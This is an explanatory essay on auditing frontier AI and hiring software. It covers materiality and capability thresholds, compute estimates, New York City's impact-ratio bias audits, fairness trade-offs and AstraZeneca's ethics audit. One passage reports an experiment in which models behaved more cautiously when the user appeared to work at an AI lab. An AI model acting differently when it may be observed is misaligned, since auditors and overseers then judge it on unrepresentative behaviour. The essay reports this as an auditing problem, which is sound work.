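# Metrics and thresholds for safety audits of frontier AI

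## What an audit of frontier AI needs

In an audit, an auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion to people who rely on it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. An auditor of frontier AI checks whether such a model, or the company behind it, meets stated requirements for safety and security. For example, the requirements might be that the model gives no useful help to someone planning a cyberattack and that thieves cannot copy it from the company's servers.

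Demand for these audits grew quickly in 2026. In July the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring large AI companies to undergo independent audits every year, ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. By September there were numerous American plans, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes, which CDT's explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to confirm that a slowdown in AI development was real. Yet no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported a few days later. A company can hire an auditor, open its files and receive a report without any accepted rule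 for what counts as failing.

### The parts of an audit

Every audit has a subject, criteria, evidence, a threshold, a conclusion and users. In the yearly audit of a company's accounts, the subject is the financial statements the managers have prepared. The criteria are the accounting rules, which neither the managers nor the auditor can change to suit the case. For evidence, the auditor counts stock, reads contracts and asks the bank to confirm the balance. The conclusion is a signed opinion, and its users are investors and lenders who will never see the ledgers.

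Large companies' financial statements nearly always contain some errors, so the auditor needs a threshold for how large an error matters, which accountants call materiality. *AS 2105* (2010), a rule from the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, requires the auditor to set an amount for the financial statements as a whole and smaller amounts for individual accounts, so that several minor errors cannot add up to a major one unnoticed.

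Suppose a company earned $100 million, its accounts show $104 million, and the auditor has set the materiality threshold at $5 million. The error is below the threshold. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, considered a 4% overstatement like this in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). They accepted 5% as a rule of thumb for a first look, but said the percentage alone can't determine whether an error is material. That depends on whether a reasonable investor would have thought the error important. A smaller error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, affects compliance with a loan agreement or raises the managers' pay. The staff also considered managers who deliberately misstate earnings by slightly less than the threshold.

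ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international guidance for auditors of company procedures, lists laws, published standards and the organisation's own policies among the possible sources of audit criteria. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that standards bodies share, the requirements are defined before the audit begins so that the auditor knows what information to collect. An auditor who writes them afterwards can fit them to the findings.

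*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led from the research institute AVERI, extends the comparison with accounting to AI. A system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's properties and risks, takes the place of the financial statements, and safety and security measures take the place of internal financial controls. The comparison works well enough for the subject and the evidence, but much less well for the criteria. Financial auditors apply existing accounting rules, whereas a frontier developer often writes its own rules in a frontier safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. An auditor can check a company against its own policy, but the result is only as useful as the policy. The paper gives the example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". Confirming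 that claim would tell the public almost nothing, so the paper recommends that auditors also apply outside standards, including informal best practice.

The threshold is the part of financial auditing that transfers least well to frontier AI. An auditor can add up accounting errors in dollars, but a skipped test, a late incident report and a leaky content filter have no common unit.

### Audits, tests and inquiries

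People often call any outside examination of a model an audit. Several of these examinations contribute to an audit or follow from one, and they support different conclusions.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give a model 200 hacking exercises and find that it solves 120 of them, or 60 per cent. This score alone is neither a pass nor a fail. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor compares it with a requirement, such as a rule that any model solving more than half the exercises needs extra safeguards before release, and then checks that the safeguards exist. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or a company. They report that at the end of 2025, outside assessments of frontier AI consisted mostly of capability tests, with little attention to how companies govern risk.

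An auditor also has to check whether a test result describes the model that the public uses. Krywko reports an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The models' behaviour changed with the user's apparent identity, and although the effects were small on average, the answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. An auditor who identifies herself may therefore see slightly better behaviour than a stranger would.

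In a red-team exercise, skilled people attack a system under agreed rules to find its failures. The method resembles penetration testing in computer security, where a company pays experts to break into its own network. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness. If every attack fails, auditors have useful evidence but can't conclude that the system is safe, because attackers with more skill, time or money might still get through. Brundage and colleagues point out that testers who imitate a hostile state's hackers may fail where the real ones would succeed.

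Certification comes after the examination. ISO/IEC define it as a statement by an independent third party that the subject has met the specified requirements, and the body that issued the statement can later suspend or withdraw it. An audit need not end in certification, and can be a good audit even if it finds that the company failed.

Unlike an audit, an incident inquiry starts from a harm that has already happened and works back to its causes. It can begin without criteria, and it often produces some. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, attention turned to how Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. A 2020 law then limited self-certification for safety-critical systems. Much of the interest in auditing frontier AI comes from the hope of writing such rules before harm occurs.

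### Model, system or organisation

An AI audit can examine a model, a deployed system or a whole company. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. The deployed system adds standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and monitoring to the model. The company decides what to train, what to release and who may access the weights.

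*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, the surrounding system and governance from the point of view of a company's own audit department. Auditing the model shows dangerous abilities most directly, but it needs scarce specialists, delays releases, and goes out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways round a model's refusals. Auditing the surrounding system relies more on ordinary computer security skills. Auditing governance, meaning who decides and who can stop a release, costs least and stays valid longest, but it reveals little about what the model can do.

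An audit can also be right about the part it examined and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and their examples are persuasive:

- An auditor clears the flagship product while staff use a riskier version internally, with wider permissions.
- Engineers switch on a new tool or relax a filter after the audit, and the same model now behaves differently.
- A model refuses a harmful request in one conversation and helps with harmless-looking pieces of it in several others.
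- The public interface is well defended but the stored weights are not, so a thief can run the model with no filters at all.

The error can understate or overstate the risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, and concede that this is hard. They grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Auditing a whole company also requires different evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents help an auditor no more than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

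### Four kinds of threshold

Discussions of AI safety use the word "threshold" for at least four different lines.

| Kind | What it settles | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | Which models or companies must undergo an audit | Every car more than three years old needs a yearly inspection |
| Capability threshold | The level of ability at which a model calls for stronger safeguards or other action | Parents lock the medicine cupboard once a toddler can climb |
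| Risk threshold | How likely and how severe a harm may be and still be acceptable | A town builds its flood wall so that water should top it no more than once a century |
| Materiality | How large an error or deviation must be before the auditor has to report it | A shop manager ignores a till that is 50 cents short and looks into one that is $50 short |

A news report that a model has "crossed the threshold" could therefore mean that its developer must hire an auditor, must add safeguards, or has exposed the public to an unacceptable danger.

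A scope threshold determines which models to audit, and the most common mistake is to treat it as a judgment about whether they are safe. Cars are inspected from the age of three because faults are then likely enough to justify checking, not because a car becomes unsafe at that age. Similarly, a model can be safe above a legal threshold for computing power or dangerous below it.

The risk from an AI model depends on what it can do, what safeguards surround it, who wants to misuse it and how much harm they could do with it. If the safeguards work, the risk may be low even when a company reports that its model has crossed a capability threshold. The auditor therefore needs to assess the safeguards separately.

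Materiality thresholds based on size are also hard to apply to AI safety. If a developer promised 50 safety tests and ran 49, the deviation would be 2%, well within accountants' rule of thumb for what is immaterial. But that percentage would be irrelevant if the missing test was the one for help with biological weapons. The PCAOB admits that auditors ordinarily cannot design procedures to catch errors that matter only because of their nature and not their size. That gap is tolerable in accounting, but errors of this kind may well matter most in AI safety.

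### Training compute as a scope threshold

Lawmakers need a scope threshold that a company can apply to itself without argument, and training compute has been a favourite. Training a model is mostly a matter of multiplying and adding numbers. Training compute is the total count of these steps, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (The similar-looking FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip.)

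For a language model of the usual design, engineers estimate the count with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two floating-point operations (FLOP) when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a law applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it would not cover this model unless the developer trained it on more text. Doubling the text, for example, would bring the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

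The compute count stands in for capability because developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more compute. A developer can also calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Appendix H of *Frontier AI Auditing* says that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are popular for similar practical reasons, because they are easier to administer and explain and companies can predict whether they will cross them.

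The main weakness of a training-compute threshold is that capability can also come from compute it doesn't count. Early rules focused on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. Brundage and colleagues point out that two other uses of compute have since grown in importance. One is reinforcement learning, a further phase of training that rewards successful answers. The other is test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a question; more of it can give better results. A law can partly fix the problem by counting reinforcement learning in the total, but test-time compute is harder to include because users consume it after training is over. Two models with identical training totals can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

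Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition that covers only models. Defining the frontier this way gets closer to what matters, but it has problems, which they acknowledge in the appendix. If progress slows, last year's best score is just below this year's, and very few systems reach it. If progress speeds up, more systems qualify. A specialised model trained on certain kinds of data could also be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests. Compute thresholds can also miss such a model if it is small.

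Every scope threshold will burden some harmless companies and miss some dangerous ones. The appendix suggests ways to reduce these errors, such as extra thresholds for particular risks and expert regulators who can grant quick exemptions. According to the appendix, any design will still be somewhat imprecise, and its strongest recommendation is to make the threshold easy to change.

Audit regimes differ most in what the auditor measures, how they define their terms, where the threshold lies, who set it and whether the company under audit can move it, and what happens when a model or a company crosses it. Definitions matter because terms such as "evaluation" and "frontier" can change meaning from one document to the next. Crossing a threshold could lead to a delayed release, a fine, or only a mention in a report.

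## New York City's fairness audit of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI software. The city council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff being considered for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. Most of these tools sort CVs or score applicants and are far simpler than frontier AI. But the auditor's task is unusually well defined, because it mainly involves counting how many people from each group the software favoured.

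### What the law requires

The council defined a covered tool broadly, as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then narrowed the definition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool now counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer who weights a software score at 40% and an interview and a work sample at 30% each therefore needs an audit, while one who weights all three equally does not, unless the score can overrule the others.

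The auditor must be capable of impartial judgment and cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the vendor can choose the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A member of the public had objected to this during the consultation, in a comment on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The commenter wrote that auditing would become an industry with its own economic interests, and that auditors in finance have to follow rules.

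Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. It must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. Applicants can ask for an alternative selection process, but the department's rule does not require the employer to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

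### How the auditor calculates the ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women on to an interview:

selection rate for men = 80 / 200 = 40%

selection rate for women = 45 / 150 = 30%

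impact ratio for women = 30% / 40% = 0.75

The women get through at three quarters of the men's rate. The men's own ratio is 1, because they are the comparison group.

The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex. The combinations can reveal a disparity that doesn't show up in the broader groups. In a worked example in the department's rule, the ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women who applied, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Partly because small groups are this sensitive, an auditor can omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the auditor explains why and reports the group's numbers.

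An impact ratio doesn't depend on sample size. Among the 350 applicants above, a gap of ten percentage points or more would appear by chance slightly more than 5% of the time even if the software treated men and women alike, so the gap narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. With 3,500 applicants and the same selection rates, a gap that large would almost never appear by chance, but the ratio would still be 0.75. The department's rule refers to a "statistically significant bias audit", but its guide for employers sets no standard for one.

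Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. This ratio is a poor guide when the employer takes only the top few applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups' rates are equal. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only 20 people, no woman gets an interview. Holistic AI, a firm that later conducted many of the city's audits, raised a related concern in its comment to the department that the metric can be misleading when scores bunch in two clusters.

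### A ratio without a pass mark

The impact ratio comes from federal practice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination, and under the doctrine of disparate impact a hiring practice can break that law without intent. This happens when the practice disproportionately screens out one group and the employer cannot show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

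The women's ratio of 0.75 in the example falls below the 0.8 threshold. The employer would need to explain the gap, but has not necessarily broken the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

New York City adopted the ratio but not the 0.8 threshold. In the department's second worked example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, but the department does not comment on that result. Its guide states that Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without violating this law. The employer may well be violating other laws against discrimination, but the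 city leaves the employer to work that out. Because the audit sets no criterion for the result, an employer can fail only on procedure, such as by hiring the auditor late or posting an incomplete summary.

Illinois instead amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice, effective January 2026, according to an August legal review by Cunningham and Witt (2026). The review describes New York's law as still in effect.

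The federal basis for the audit has changed much more. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because unequal results could make them liable regardless of intent. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*).

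The opinion did not repeal the four-fifths rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advised that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* added that the guidelines remained codified and that private plaintiffs could still sue. But the rule has lost most of its federal support, and the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

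Rescission would not change New York's calculation, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule. The list of groups is more vulnerable, because the city took its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce each year. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and on December 8 its commissioners voted 2–1 to end the reporting requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Auditors can presumably keep using the old categories, but the city's definition will then refer to a federal requirement that no longer exists. The council could avoid this problem by listing the categories itself.

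### Competing measures of fairness

A threshold of 0.8 would have let auditors pass or fail the software. It would also have committed the city to one definition of fairness, equal selection rates, which doesn't account for who is qualified for the job.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. These shares are called base rates.

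| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants the tool selects | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unqualified applicants the tool selects | 100 | 40 |
| All applicants the tool selects | 500 | 200 |

The tool treats the groups equally by two common measures. Its true positive rate, the share of qualified people it selects, is 80% in each group. Its precision, the share of selected people who are qualified, is also 80% in each. But its false positive rate, the share of unqualified people it selects, is 20% in group A (100 of 500), four times the 5% in group B (40 of 800). The impact ratio for group B is 20% / 50% = 0.4, far below four-fifths.

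Better engineering alone would not remove the difference in false positive rates, because the other quantities fix it:

false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

With a true positive rate and a precision of 80%, the first two terms multiply to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The last term is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for group A and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rates are 20% and 5%. When base rates differ, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unless it selects no unqualified people.

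Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, set out this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. A given score should correspond to the same probability of the predicted outcome in both groups, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. No scoring method can meet all three conditions except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates.

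Both papers relate to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for either race. Both claims could be true because they used different measures and the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

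Enforcing the four-fifths rule on the hiring tool would also have drawbacks, and an employer could reasonably object to either way of doing it. Raising group B's selection rate to 40% would mean selecting 400 of its members, of whom at most 200 are qualified, so precision in that group could not exceed 50%. Cutting group A's rate to 25% instead would mean rejecting at least half of its qualified applicants.

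A good argument for the impact ratio is that nobody observes the base rates directly. In practice, "qualified" often means similar to people whom managers rated highly in the past. If those managers underrated group B, more than a fifth of its applicants may be qualified, and the equal precision in the table partly results from biased records. An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without deciding who deserved the job, but for the same reason, the ratio alone cannot distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one applied to unequal pools of applicants. The federal rule dealt with this by treating a low ratio as grounds for further inquiry, which New York's law does not require.

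### Compliance and enforcement

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The evidence doesn't show that the 95% of employers that published no audit were breaking the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls within the definition, and those without a covered tool have nothing to publish. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, has judged its software to be out of scope, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers also have an incentive to decide that their software isn't covered, because they then avoid paying for an audit and possibly publishing evidence that a plaintiff can use.

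Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, while more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Not all of that software would meet the city's definition, so the gap doesn't show how many companies violated the law. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

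The city relied mainly on complaints, although it could have asked employers what software they used. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department responsible. Complaints were a weak source of information because applicants mostly learn about a tool from the employer's notice, which non-compliant employers fail to give.

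The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The gap between the two reviews is striking because the law's central requirement is a simple division. If reviewers can miss this much in a table of selection rates, they are likely to miss more in a frontier developer's account of its safeguards.

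The published results look better when counted by ratio than by audit. Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct audit reports, in which 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, using a larger collection, found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would have at least one below it. Real ratios are not independent, but the difference between the two counts matters for adding a pass mark. A rule that every group must reach 0.8 would fail many tools because of a few applicants in a small group, while a rule based on the average could hide serious harm to one group.

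### What the definitions let employers avoid

The city could write such an exact audit because employers have records of who applied and who got through. The numbers can be very large. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the department in its comment on the draft rule that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. Federal agencies had also defined the groups and chosen a ratio decades earlier. Few AI audits start with so much of the work done. The drug company AstraZeneca, for instance, had to turn broad ethical principles into something an auditor could check.

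The definitions also limit what the audit examines. The required groups cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this omission and the way the law defines a covered tool partly to industry lobbying, citing the analysis of public comments in *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024). The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job, and the department's guide exempts software that decides whom to invite to apply. If a recruiter's program sent invitations almost entirely to men, and a second program then selected men and women from the resulting pool at identical rates, the audit of the second program would show a ratio of 1.

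Employers also have some choice over the data. Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use, but they can pool records from several employers and from different kinds of job. Suppose two firms use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool selects 50 men and 25 women at the first firm, and 25 men and 50 women at the second. Each firm has an impact ratio of 0.5. In the pooled records, the tool has selected 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1, and both firms can post the pooled audit.

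Pooling makes it hard to know whose hiring an audit describes. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by different companies, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published figures from the same analyses of tools sold by HireVue. Employers can also restrict the data to a certain period or region, though the summary should explain why. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argue that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

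When historical data are too scarce, an auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined used test data. One auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores will tend to be similar across groups regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

Missing demographic information is the more common problem. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, demographic information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority.

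The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the software selected 45 of 150 women. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 / 200 = 22.5%. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 95 / 200 = 47.5%. Since the men's rate was 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19, but the published audit would show only 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

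Auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison in the impact ratio. The city's definition uses the most selected group, so a ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Some vendors and auditors nonetheless drew sweeping conclusions. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool failed.

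## AstraZeneca's ethics audit and the step from principles to procedures

New York City gave its auditors a formula, but a company that wants to audit its AI against ethical principles usually starts with only words such as "fair" and "accountable". Mittelstadt (2019) noted that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published such principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that AI ethics guidelines converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. However, the guidelines differed substantially on what those principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

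Mittelstadt argues that much of the apparent agreement on principles comes from vague wording. People can sincerely endorse fairness and still disagree about whether the hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.4 is fair, so an auditor can't determine from the principle whether the tool passes.

Medicine also relies on broad principles, which the lists of principles for AI closely resemble. But doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and they have ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of past cases to turn principles into working rules. In 2019 AI developers had no equivalent. Mittelstadt's complaint about weak legal accountability is dated, because governments have since passed AI laws. He is still right that someone has to make a value judgement at each stage between a principle and a practical requirement, and that wide agreement on the principle doesn't justify the requirement.

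### The AstraZeneca audit

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, uses AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published principles stating that its data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. A compliance document then broke each principle into more specific commitments. For fairness, for example, the company committed to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". This is more concrete than "fair", but a team that tried to use such datasets and failed would still comply.

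The company also wrote a guide for developers, set up a board to review high-risk uses, and hired an outside firm to audit its progress. Mökander and Floridi followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sat in on meetings, and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). A confidentiality agreement prevents them from naming the auditor, which they describe as a leading professional services firm. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, which is a reason for caution, although much of what the two report is unflattering.

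In the last quarter of 2021, the auditors reviewed how the company governed AI as a whole and then examined selected projects in depth, using interviews and documents. They did not review code or data sets in detail, or test any model. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". Even this "relatively light-touch" audit took about 2,000 hours of work over 14 weeks, equivalent to nearly four people working full time.

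The first difficulty was deciding what the audit should cover. AstraZeneca's internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. The company listed examples instead of defining AI. An ordinary statistical test in data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that sorted patients into the arms of a clinical trial was in scope. The examples helped managers decide about their own projects but did not produce a complete list of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects for close review. The audit could not rule out that managers had hidden their worst projects, though nothing suggests that they did.

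Consistency between units was also hard to achieve, because AstraZeneca lets its business areas run themselves. Research staff, many of whom work with patients or their data, tended to think of risks to patients, while sales staff thought of financial and contractual ones. "High-risk" could therefore mean different things in different departments. Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same procedures across the company to check compliance with laws and regulations, but adapting more open-ended risk reviews to each unit.

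Relying on suppliers also made the principles harder to apply. The compliance document called for inclusive training data, but when the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee said that the company had no access to it and that they would have to ask the external partner. If a company applies its principles strictly only to systems it builds itself, managers have a reason to buy, rather than build, the systems that would be hardest to defend.

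The company took over six months to write the principles and another year to spread them, yet some parts of it still hadn't heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived. The approaching audit did prompt managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures. The case shows that a large company can carry out an ethics audit, but Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards, so it is unclear how much good such an audit does.

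### Auditing the process or the results

AstraZeneca's auditors examined process, checking whether the company had sound procedures and whether staff followed them, whereas New York's auditors examine results, and how an employer or vendor developed its software barely matters to them. If an AI system reads chest X-rays, a process auditor would ask whether the team had checked the training images for under-represented groups of patients and who had signed off the check, while a results auditor would count how many tumours the system missed in each group.

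Each approach can miss what the other finds. The team may complete every check and still build a system that overlooks tumours in older women. Or the system may do well in this year's count while nobody watches for changes in the hospital's scanners that will make it worse next year.

Process audits require less access to trade secrets, and the auditor can suggest improvements before anything goes wrong. But Mökander and Floridi concede that an audit without technical elements is "fundamentally unable" to verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. Results alone are not enough for frontier AI either. An auditor can count thousands of hiring decisions, but should not wait for AI-assisted attacks to happen before assessing the risk. The auditor therefore has to combine evidence about process with tests that serve as proxies for the harm.

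### Two written procedures

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a five-stage procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before a product launches. They illustrate it with two invented products: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's principles apply. They also assess its likely social impact, drawing on outside experts and marginalised groups.
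2. **Mapping.** They record who built each part, interview the staff and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and what would follow. The photo booth might fail people with autism, or people from cultures where smiling for a camera is unusual.
3. **Collecting documents.** They check that the engineers have described the model and its training data. In the booth's data, about 78% of the people pictured are 45 or younger.
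4. **Testing.** They try inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the list, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree on remedies with the engineers, and write a report. A design history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, keeps the records together.

The company might fix the photo booth by retraining the model on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on. The child abuse tool is much harder to fix. A false alarm may break up a family, and a missed case may end in a child's death, so the company might have to cancel the project.

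Engineers who receive such a report will want to know what level of performance is acceptable. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be, but they don't answer the question. They observe that safety engineers usually set a threshold below which a risk is tolerable, and suggest that people working on ethics could develop similar standards.

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) offered a more detailed procedure for companies that would have to show that a high-risk system complied with the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. Its core is an internal protocol of 40 items covering a system's whole life: nine for design, 11 for development, 11 for evaluation, seven for operation and two for retirement. Each item names the person who must answer, such as the project manager or the data scientist, and the evidence to supply.

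The company then produces two shorter documents from the protocol. A summary datasheet goes to the EU's database of high-risk systems, and an optional scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers.

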